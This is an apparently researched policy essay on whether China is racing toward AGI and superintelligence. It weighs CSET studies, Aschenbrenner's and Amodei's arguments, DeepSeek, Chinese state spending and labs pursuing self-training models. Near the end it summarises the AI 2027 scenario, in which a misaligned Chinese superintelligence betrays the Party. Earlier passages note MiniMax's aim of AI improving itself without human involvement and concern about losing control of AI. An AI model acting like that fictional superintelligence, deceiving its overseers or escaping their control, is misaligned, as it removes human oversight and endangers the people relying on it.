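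They described about 30 Chinese organisations on three possible paths to it. The paths were mainstream machine learning (including large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text), AI modelled on the brain, and connecting brains to computers. They chose organisations for their standing, achievements, published research or declared intentions. Alibaba's research academy, for example, had announced a trillion-parameter model in 2021 and wanted it to become the world's leading general AI model.

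One case study by Hannas and colleagues shows how loose their evidence could be. Xiamen University had once hosted a project to build an artificial brain, and they searched for signs that it had returned to such work. They found a well-known AGI researcher listed as a visiting professor, slides on how to define AGI, and a professor who thought that solving one flaw in machine learning was the key to AGI. They admitted that they hadn't found a "hot" AGI programme, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference". Anyone who searched that generously could find an AGI programme at many universities, including American ones.

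The follow-up, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, came out in 2023 and was more systematic. Hannas and his co-authors began with known "bottlenecks", abilities that AI lacked and that studying human thought might help to provide. They sorted these into twelve categories of precursors to AGI:

- emotion, self-awareness, memory, perception and common-sense reasoning;
- learning from few examples, and planning by trial and error;
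- robots that learn by moving about, brain-inspired AI, and chips that imitate neurons;
- links between people and computers, and generative models such as large language models.

They then searched Chinese and English databases for papers that scientists in China had published between 2018 and 2022, and found about 500. To find more, they scored each paper, giving two points for an expert's approval and one each for a good journal, national funding, frequent citation and many downloads. If a paper scored three or more, they looked up other work by the scientists who wrote it. After further searches by scientist, institute and funding code, and several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers.

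CSET found papers in all twelve categories, and another 61 that discussed AGI without tackling a specific problem. The 850 papers had more than 2,000 authors. Seventeen of the 20 organisations that the 2022 study had singled out for an interest in AGI appeared. They averaged 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for Chinese institutions overall. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were "genuine and must be taken seriously".

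The figures show that many capable Chinese scientists were working on problems that a builder of AGI might have to solve. They don't show what share of Chinese AI research this was, because CSET excluded thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars and drones. CSET also didn't run the same search on American papers, so the study can't establish whether 850 is a lot. A paper on robot navigation could count even if its authors had never thought about AGI. CSET acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the experts' choices of what to include.

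One of the headline figures is also too high. CSET says that five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or 70% of the total. But 587 is the sum of the five institutions' separate counts, so a paper with authors at two of them counts twice. The counts for the twelve most prolific institutions add up to 883, more than all the papers in the study. Beijing was clearly the main centre, but its real share must be lower if any of the five institutions, two of which are parts of the same academy, wrote papers together.

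A bigger problem is that CSET's 2023 study did not focus on large language models, which have since produced most of the progress that makes AGI look close. CSET did concede that modelling human thought might not be the quickest or most likely path to AGI. A count of papers also doesn't measure compute, and a developer short of chips can publish a great deal without coming close to building AGI.

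Some of the fear came from interpretations of China's 2017 AI plan. The plan mentions a "first-mover advantage" in AI. Hannas and colleagues took this to imply an ever-widening gap, because AI would produce better versions of itself, but the State Council had written nothing about an intelligence explosion. In 2022 they carefully distinguished general AI from human-level AI, but the 2023 summary equates the two. It also states that China announced in the 2017 plan that it intended to create AGI, though the plan's few ambiguous phrases don't support that claim.

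The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, is better evidence of official interest. CSET reports that it gained national status in 2022 as the host of China's only state key laboratory for general AI. So the state was paying for research aimed at general AI, though a national laboratory is far from a crash programme.

In 2022, Hannas and colleagues warned that fair-minded Americans might take Chinese proclamations at face value, absorb alarmist commentary, and support a crash programme that started an unnecessary arms race. They compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. To prevent this, they recommended monitoring Chinese research closely.

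### The pause letter and the sceptics of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 the following March. A week later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the signatories. Schmidt told an Australian newspaper that he opposed the pause because it would simply benefit China.

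"But China" has been the standard answer to such proposals ever since. That argument holds only if Chinese developers are close enough behind for six months to matter, and can keep going without American models to learn from. In *Foreign Affairs* that June, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding disputed the first condition, estimating that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. They concluded that the US could regulate AI without falling behind. If they were right, a six-month pause would have shortened the US lead by a quarter at most.

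An essay that circulated on AI safety forums in 2023 went much further, arguing that the two countries were not in an AGI race at all. It argued first that China could not get the hardware. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, the US and its allies had stopped selling them to China, and Beijing had tried and failed since the 1990s to build an industry that could make its own. The essay also argued that a party obsessed with censorship would not tolerate a powerful language model, because nobody can guarantee that one will never mention the Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese models would therefore stay weak, or the government would shut them down after a scandal. The essay's example of a weak model was Ernie Bot, from the search company Baidu, which early users rated slightly below GPT-3, then almost three years old.

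Readers objected at once. One pointed out that China had 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers and might make up for its weaker chips with quantity. Another thought the chip controls would only make China build its own industry faster. The first reader agreed that the US would easily win a race under conditions at the time, but saw no reason to think China would stop if the US did.

Later events refuted the political argument. The essay predicted that draft rules from April 2023 would prohibit powerful models altogether, but the final version, published in July, exempted systems that were not offered to the Chinese public. DeepSeek and others later released strong models, and the authorities did not shut them down. By 2026 even Anthropic, which wants a longer American lead, estimated that lead at only several months. The hardware argument has held up better, since compute is still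 China's main weakness, but this weakness did not keep Chinese models nearly as far behind as the essay predicted.

Another sceptic, O'Shaughnessy (2023), doubted superintelligence itself. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, he called the assumptions behind the idea uncertain. These are that more data and computing power will keep producing better systems, that investors will keep paying for them, and that statistical methods can overcome basic flaws such as inventing facts and failing in unfamiliar situations. He added that in the most celebrated scientific discoveries "by AI", people had done the crucial work by recasting old problems in a form that suited the software.

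Most of these premises now look wrong, though each looked reasonable in September 2023. Investors kept funding AI, on a scale few people then imagined. More computing power and new training methods kept producing better systems, which now work for long periods without help. They still make things up at times, but that hasn't stopped them from doing original research. Policymakers can no longer dismiss the prospect of superintelligence on the grounds O'Shaughnessy gave, though none of this proves that it is near.

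His policy advice doesn't depend on those premises, and part of it was about China. He thought the Biden administration had so far balanced the benefits of the chip controls against the danger of inflaming great-power conflict. He warned that a belief that superintelligence was imminent could tip that balance towards extreme measures whose benefits might not justify the consequences. A detailed proposal for such measures appeared within nine months.

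### Aschenbrenner's chain of reasoning

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June, while setting up an investment firm focused on AGI, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about 165 pages long. The essays combined existing fears of Chinese AI and of superintelligence into a single argument in which each step depends on the one before.

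He began with two trends. The compute used to train the best models was roughly tripling every year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together, these gave a tenfold gain each year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He reckoned that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken AI from the level of a preschool child to that of a clever secondary-school pupil, and that another jump of that size would make AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies as AI researchers and might make a decade of progress in a year or less, which would bring superintelligence soon afterwards.

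Aschenbrenner then turned to military power. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition destroyed a large Iraqi army with very few losses, thanks to technology that was perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead. He reasoned that if superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two could be as decisive, and might even allow the leader to disarm a nuclear power. This argument applies Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage to the United States and China, and it has the same weakness, since the rival can act while it still has its missiles.

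Aschenbrenner thought the common view that China was too far behind to matter was complacent, because American labs protected their secrets so badly that they were in effect handing them to the Communist Party. In the short run, he worried less about the theft of a finished model's weights than about the theft of algorithms, which could be worth as much as a data centre ten times the size. He expected China to make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood what AGI meant. It could make up for inferior chips by producing them in large numbers, and it could power them easily because it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole US had.

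From this he concluded that the US would have to rush through the most dangerous period in the history of the technology if it were only two months ahead when the intelligence explosion began. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. He thought an agreement with Beijing was unlikely to hold before then, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He predicted that the US government would take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project.

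The mathematical race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports Aschenbrenner on one point: a longer lead allows a careful leader to take more precautions. But a lead over China does little for a company whose closest competitor is in the same city. If one American lab is two years ahead of China and two months ahead of another American lab, it has only two months for extra precautions before the other lab catches up. Aschenbrenner's government project was meant to solve this by bringing the labs together. It would also be the clearest possible signal to Beijing that AGI justified a crash effort. Aschenbrenner predicted a Chinese crash effort but had no evidence that one was already under way.

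His dates have held up better than his critics'. The Chinese reaction is still the weakest step in his argument, since almost everything he recommended would make that reaction more likely.

### Amodei's entente

In October 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a gentler version in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente", after the alliances of the early twentieth century. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and deny or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking tools. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and accepting the offer.

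Unlike a plain race, Amodei's proposal gives China a way out. But Beijing would have to watch its rivals build a superior force, then trust them to keep their promise when they no longer needed its agreement. A government that believed Amodei's account of how powerful AI would become might prefer to steal the technology, or threaten Taiwan's chip factories, while it still could. The entente also works only if the democracies can control the AI they build. Amodei took the danger of losing control seriously elsewhere, but moving fast enough to stay ahead leaves less time to deal with it.

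### A Manhattan Project for AGI

A government crash programme became an official recommendation on 19 November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on US dealings with China, and it had held a hearing on AI and other emerging technologies that February. The top recommendation of the report's 32, according to MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI before anyone else. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and they wanted the Pentagon to give the project's supplies the highest national priority.

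In 2021 Schmidt's commission had asked for research money and a government that could use AI. Now a congressional body wanted to race to AGI, which it defined as AI that was at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The definition contradicts itself, because an AI that only equals people doesn't surpass the sharpest of them. Its second half describes superintelligence.

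Aschenbrenner's essays had been widely read in Washington and Silicon Valley for five months by then, and the resemblance is obvious, but it doesn't prove he was the source. People in the industry had compared their work to the atomic bomb for years, and O'Shaughnessy noted in 2023 that some Anthropic employees called themselves modern-day Oppenheimers.

One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report's 793 pages for evidence of this and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommended racing to build it. It did document China's wish for a strong AI industry that could withstand American restrictions. Lovely also found mistakes that suggested nobody with technical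 knowledge had checked the text, such as repeated references to a non-existent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, which is a company, as "a closed model".

He argued that a commission calling for a militarised race should have shown that there was an opponent, though he did not claim that China wasn't racing. Like Hannas and colleagues, he drew a comparison with the supposed missile gap of the Cold War. It helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up, until new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the US had dozens.

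One reader accepted that China had probably not been racing so far, but objected that Lovely had relied on the 2017 plan, which didn't show what Chinese leaders privately believed seven years later. Lovely replied that he had also cited more recent material, and that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was itself fairly convincing evidence against one. That reply is too strong, because the failure would be convincing only if the commissioners had searched hard, and their report contains so little about AGI in China that they may barely have looked. CSET's studies, despite their faults, would have given them something to cite, though only as evidence of research, not of a race.

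So Lovely was right that the commission hadn't made its case, and the question of what China was doing remained open. His reader thought the answer might depend on Washington, because a country that saw the US racing with hostile intentions would have little choice but to join in. The White House did not adopt the commission's language, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 doesn't mention AGI. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the omission because the term has no clear definition and is irrelevant to the main questions of national policy.

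## 2025: DeepSeek, and whether China is trying to build superintelligence

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in writing before it answers. In mathematics and programming it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. Less than two years before, Toner, Xiao and Ding had judged Chinese language models to be at least two or three years behind.

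### A near match on a small budget

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general language model it had released in December. It gave the model many problems whose answers a computer could check, and had it write several solutions to each. Solutions that reached the right answer earned a reward, and training then made similar reasoning more likely. One experimental version learned this way to write longer solutions, check its steps and start again when stuck, without worked examples to imitate. DeepSeek published its method along with the weights, whereas OpenAI had kept its own method secret.

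The price caused the most excitement. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Digital Trends' *DeepSeek readies the next AI disruption with self-improving models* drew the popular conclusion that a frontier reasoning model doesn't necessarily require billions of dollars. But the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek pointed out. It also assumed the chips were rented, so it didn't include the cost of buying them.

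R1 didn't show that the chip controls had failed, either, since Chinese firms could buy the H800 legally until October 2023. It also didn't show that compute had stopped mattering. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that computing power was his biggest constraint and that the gap with the US was mainly in resources, not know-how, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

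A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Many people in Washington had assumed that the US was years ahead and that the controls would keep it there. After R1, it was hard to believe the lead was that large, and the controls' ability to preserve it looked doubtful to anyone who didn't know when DeepSeek had bought its chips.

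In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) listed the lessons that Western countries had drawn from R1: the gap with China was narrower than they had imagined, bigger models might not be the only way forward, and the US had no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. They added their own lesson, that R1 confirmed a race to AGI, a goal DeepSeek shared with the Chinese government. Their evidence is DeepSeek's description of itself and CSET's own 2023 study. But R1 came from a private company funded by the profits of its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, so although it revealed a good deal about the abilities of Chinese engineers, it is very little evidence of the Politburo's goals.

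Some Chinese investors changed their minds too. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent venture capitalist, had dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional" and saw no point in talking to the start-ups. In February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI. Presumably it helped that DeepSeek had come close to the American companies on a budget Chinese investors could imagine funding.

### What officials say

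In April 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate between a Believer, who argued that China was racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who argued that it wasn't. They debated only China's intentions, not whether it could succeed. For ChinaTalk, taking AGI seriously meant expecting AI to surpass people in essentially every relevant cognitive field within years, and investing accordingly. That level of ability is close to what people usually mean by superintelligence in debates like this one.

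The Believer's best quotation came from the Politburo, which in April 2023 stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. China's top leaders had never used the term before. ChatGPT was a few months old and everyone was talking about AGI, so the Believer thought the leaders must at least have discussed AI with human-level intelligence. The Skeptic replied that the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, and that Chinese state media usually explain what a big announcement meant. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily cited the Politburo meeting and contrasted specialised AI with systems that can do several kinds of task, which it described as still in their "early stages".

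The bureaucracy also seems to have interpreted the phrase modestly. The industry ministry made AGI a focus of a new funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own AGI initiatives, but their detailed plans were mostly about healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

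For more recent evidence, the Believer cited a February 2025 article in People's Daily by Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. Gao wrote that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. The Believer also noted that Liang Wenfeng had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Skeptic replied that hardware firms such as Huawei got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's work report, which Liang had supposedly discussed with Li, covered applications and AI-enabled phones. The meeting with Li was also on the day R1 came out, so it can't have been a reaction to the shock the release caused. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", which the Believer dismissed as diplomacy.

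The evidence available in early 2025 favored the Skeptic, but the government's wording has since become harder to explain away. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, in which the government says it wants to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能. The plan's next sentence uses another term, 通用大模型, for general-purpose large models, which already exist. Officials would hardly need to explore pathways to something they already had, so 通用人工智能 probably does mean AGI here. Still, the goal is one clause in a long plan, listed after robots and swarm intelligence, and has no target date.

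### What China spends

In January 2025 the Bank of China promised the AI industry a trillion yuan over five years. The next month Alibaba said it would invest more than 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than all its capital spending from 2015 to 2024. ChinaTalk compared these sums with American ones:

| Spending | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, AI industry programme | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | $28 billion |
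| Alibaba, cloud and AI infrastructure | 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years | $17.5 billion |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project | | $100 billion intended |
| Amazon, 2024 | | $77.8 billion |
| Microsoft, 2024 | | $75.6 billion |
| Google, 2024 | | $52.6 billion |

The launch of the Bank of China programme impressed the Believer. The bank's chairman called large models a strategic pillar of national security in front of every major ministry, and computing centres were a stated priority. But the Skeptic noted that the money would also go to robots, low-flying aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials. State banks dislike risk, and trying to build AGI is about as risky as an investment can be.

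No major Chinese AI start-up had a known valuation above $3.3 billion, while OpenAI's was $300 billion. DeepSeek had no known valuation because it had no outside investors.

These figures are better evidence of resources than of intent. A company that spends as much in three years as it did in the previous ten is making an enormous effort by its own standards, even if Google spends three times as much each year. But the figures are evidence against a crash programme by the state, which could have concentrated far larger sums on one or two developers.

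Chinese investors have since become much bolder. Shares in Z.ai (Zhipu) rose by around 2,000% in the six months after it went public in January 2026, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026). In November, The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* put DeepSeek's implied valuation at $86 billion, after it raised roughly 100 billion yuan. The Skeptic's claim that Chinese investors would not back AGI is out of date, but the gap in spending remains. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

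### What the laboratories want

Chinese AI founders are much less ambiguous about their aims than their government is. "Our destination is AGI," said Liang. Tang Jie of Z.ai spoke of research on superintelligence and how to align it. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March. Qian's list of openly interested start-ups therefore looks too short, since it included only DeepSeek and Z.ai.

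The Skeptic gave counterexamples. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, thought the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI had backed away from building its own foundation models.

Founders can also talk about AGI to attract researchers and money. But Liang turned down outside investors for years, complaining that they wanted quick profits, and when he accepted them in 2026, he told them that AGI came before profit. Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* reports that Z.ai, by then a listed company, said it would not pursue short-term income from AI applications. This willingness to forgo money is a stronger sign of sincerity than a slogan, although in 2026 investors were rewarding this kind of ambition.

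The most explicit statement came from Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, one of the largest companies. He had already named AGI as Alibaba's ultimate goal, on the grounds that wages make up half of world output. In September 2025, at the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou, he said that AGI was now a certainty and only a starting point, and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people. In the three stages he described, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally learns directly from the physical world and improves itself.

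Wu's speech is hard to reconcile with the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu also had a commercial motive, since Alibaba rents out computing power and customers who expect superintelligence will want a lot of it. American chief executives have the same incentive, but most people still take their stated goals seriously.

### Where the chips are

A developer trying to build superintelligence with today's methods would want as many advanced chips as possible in one place. In early 2025 American companies were assembling clusters of 100,000 chips, and nobody in China was. The Believer blamed the export controls. The Skeptic answered that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several such clusters, but had spread them over many small sites, some of them underused. The Skeptic thought China lacked belief in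 AGI more than it lacked chips.

That goes too far. Many of those chips were Nvidia H20s, weakened to comply with the controls, and they belonged to rival companies with customers to serve. Even if Alibaba had believed completely in AGI, it couldn't have used ByteDance's chips. The state could have forced the companies to pool their hardware, but it didn't. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, also found that the allocation of chips to companies was wasteful.

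Later evidence supports the Skeptic's reading of the government. When Washington relaxed its controls to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. If Beijing had expected superintelligence within two or three years, it would probably have taken every chip it could get. Limiting imports is roughly what a government would do if it expected a long contest in which the US might cut off supplies again.

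ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won the debate, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no moonshot project or central push. It thought the Believer's best point was that DeepSeek had changed the conversation, but much of the excitement had gone into applications, such as building DeepSeek into air conditioners. It also thought "China" was too crude a unit of analysis, and warned that the arguments dated from early 2025 and might soon change. Since then, the evidence about investors and laboratories has changed a good deal, but the evidence about the government has changed much less.

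### Wuhan and "AI+"

A month after the debate, Hannas, Chang and Chou argued that Western observers were looking for AGI in the wrong place. They wrote that state-funded institutes in Wuhan were pursuing it through "embodiment", in which an AI learns from acting in a real or simulated environment instead of from text. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry. The next year Peking University opened an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator".

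The simulator models a city with up to millions of artificial people, so that officials can test a policy before adopting it. Its designers give the AI values in advance, partly to keep it in line with the Party's priorities. The AI is meant to learn from human behaviour while helping to manage it, and to become more general as it learns. Zhu Songchun, the project's chief scientist, who also runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, expects the system to be useful for monitoring population flows and giving early warning of problems. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the system to other cities if it succeeds.

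The study is good evidence that the Chinese state pays for research it calls AGI and wants AI for social control, but it is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. In September 2024 Wuhan's AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 400 million billion calculations a second. An Nvidia H100 manages roughly one petaflop at the precision commonly used in training, so the centre had the computing power of about 400 H100s, perhaps a fifth of what DeepSeek used for V3. Embodied AI might need less compute, as Zhu's slogan "small data, big tasks" suggests, but nobody has shown that it leads to AGI, while language models have improved greatly since 2024.

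Zhu is skeptical of large language models. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) quotes him calling the field exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance, and reports that the chief engineer of the cyberspace regulator considered large models overhyped. So some of the public money that Beijing explicitly labels as AGI research has gone to people who doubt the method behind most of the progress. That could be a sensible hedge, but it isn't how a government behaves when it is sure that large models are about to become superintelligent.

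China's national policy focuses on applying AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" guidelines, which call for AI in science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The main targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Writing in The Wire China that September, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke took "AI+" as a sign that Beijing cared about development rather than AGI, and saw no trace of a Manhattan-type project.

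Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same policy. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that frontier breakthroughs and the spread of applications are two main parts of the strategy and support each other. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how this could work: cheap open models go into factories, logistics networks and robots, which then generate real-world data. Revenue from customers can also pay for the next model.

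"AI+" fits either view, because a government that wanted only growth would adopt it, and so might one that wanted AGI and needed somebody to pay for it. Under its targets, officials will have to answer in 2027 for how many people and businesses use AI. Xi has even worried about too much enthusiasm, asking in July 2025 whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

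### Several races, and models that train themselves

Brookings described Chinese developers in early 2026 as running several races at once: to get more from scarce chips, to win users around the world with open models, and to put AI into phones, cars and robots. It attributed this partly to policy and partly to necessity, since they couldn't match American spending on compute. It said AGI was a less common topic in China, though Liang and Wu were exceptions.

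The exceptions have multiplied. On 10 January 2026, leading figures from Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit covered in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. By autumn, Chinese laboratories were openly pursuing recursive self-improvement, the process that could set off an intelligence explosion.

MiniMax published an early example in March, in which its M2.7 model spent more than 100 rounds improving another model's programming performance without human help. In each round it analyzed failures, changed the code, ran tests and decided whether to keep the change. Performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. The model handled 30% to 50% of the research team's workflow, and people stepped in for critical decisions. MiniMax wants later systems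 to run the whole process "without human involvement".

In September, Z.ai raised $5 billion and set aside about 60% of the net proceeds for its next GLM models, a "fully self-training" system and the computing infrastructure for both. *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, a report on the stock exchange filing by the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, describes the plan. Each generation of the model would build the next one's training environment. It would produce and filter the training data, invent tasks and programs to check the answers, and speed up the software that runs on the chips. People would still spot-check the data.

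That is still far from a machine that needs no human help. 凤凰网's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026) reports that no company has achieved full self-training, and that Z.ai's managers say the hardest part is getting a model to judge for itself when to stop training and how to correct its mistakes. Later that month, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage road map. In the first stage, an AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed, and in the last, it keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* notes that the researchers gave no timetable.

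Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, because they would also have to improve their hardware and test themselves in the real world. His point about hardware is a good one, and it applies more strongly to Chinese companies than to American ones. But "nonsense" was already too strong by then, since AI was writing most of the code at the leading American companies and speeding up their research.

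### Could a Chinese firm get there anyway?

A Chinese firm could build a superintelligence even if Beijing isn't racing to build one. In the US, private companies built ChatGPT and Claude with private money and little government involvement. DeepSeek also built R1 without a state programme.

The conclusion would still hold if Chinese firms couldn't succeed without the state, or if the state would stop them. Money is no longer much of an obstacle for the best-known laboratories, but chips are. The government has a great deal of influence over the chip supply, because it decides on imports and pays for domestic factories. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the shortage as a "managed condition rather than a crisis", and one of the burdens on Chinese laboratories is the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese chips. The shortage may keep these laboratories behind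 for years, but it doesn't prevent them from building superintelligence later, particularly if American companies show which methods work.

The Chinese authorities have censored chatbots and delayed their release, but they have not capped how capable a model may be. A state-owned AI fund was expected to put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly prioritizes AGI research over quick profits despite billions in funding*. The Party could still intervene if a laboratory got close to building something the Party feared. It would have to intervene before DeepSeek released the model, because Liang expects to keep his best models open.

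So the lack of a state race makes it much less likely that China will build superintelligence first, but only somewhat less likely that a Chinese firm will follow. In the summer of 2026, after Moonshot and Z.ai released strong new models, The Wire China called it a misconception to infer from Beijing's interest in deployment that Chinese laboratories weren't working at the frontier.

### Signs of a change

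ChinaTalk suggested watching for the government or major investors to concentrate resources radically while changing their tone in public. Some of this has begun, though each example so far has a more ordinary explanation.

The clearest sign of a crash programme would be a change in who gets chips, because the programme would have to take them from somebody. China is building a national network to pool computing resources, and in December 2025 it launched an AI platform on a supercomputer network that links more than 30 research institutions. According to Mondo's *Kinezi pustili u rad AI megamrežu i pretekli Ameriku*, the platform has more than 1,000 users and runs about 100 kinds of scientific work, such as materials research and biotechnology. Sharing computers among that many users is nearly the opposite of giving them all to one developer for a single huge training run. An order for Alibaba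 and ByteDance to hand over their best chips would be a real change, as would a sudden end to the limits on importing Nvidia chips.

Secrecy has increased. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent a month discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* adds that the officials considered making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and limiting who may fund start-ups. They had not reached a decision. The officials were also worried about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to Chinese computer systems, and they may have been responding to Washington, which had barred foreigners from using Mythos in June. It would be stronger evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence if DeepSeek stopped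 publishing its methods and weights, or if well-known researchers stopped publishing altogether.

Chinese leaders' tone has hardened as well. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the US, according to Mint. Earlier that year Xi told entrepreneurs and officials to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to a New York Times report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. Chinese leaders have used that phrase about many technologies, and the same report says they put practical applications ahead of AGI.

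A central project might be hard to see. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculates that a vast military command complex near Beijing could hide a data centre for AGI. He admits that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that the Party would conceal them. If a lack of evidence counts as support for a secret programme, the claim can't be disproved. But such a programme would leave traces elsewhere, because it would need huge amounts of electricity, scarce chips that other companies would miss, and some of the few hundred people in China who know how to train a leading model.

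## April 2025: AI 2027, a scenario with a misaligned Chinese superintelligence

In April 2025, the month of ChinaTalk's debate, a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which China doesn't race to build AGI until mid-2026 and ends up with a superintelligence that betrays it. The story describes month by month how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance.

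The two main companies are fictional. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, and DeepCent stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but that it would probably arrive later. AI 2027 has two endings, which branch from one American decision in October 2027. The Communist Party doesn't get a superintelligence that obeys it in either ending.

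### A late start and a theft

In the story, China's General Secretary prefers factories to software companies, which he distrusts. In mid-2026 hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore AGI, and he starts to nationalise AI research. Companies first share ideas, then model weights, and within a year the best researchers have merged into a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go to its new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

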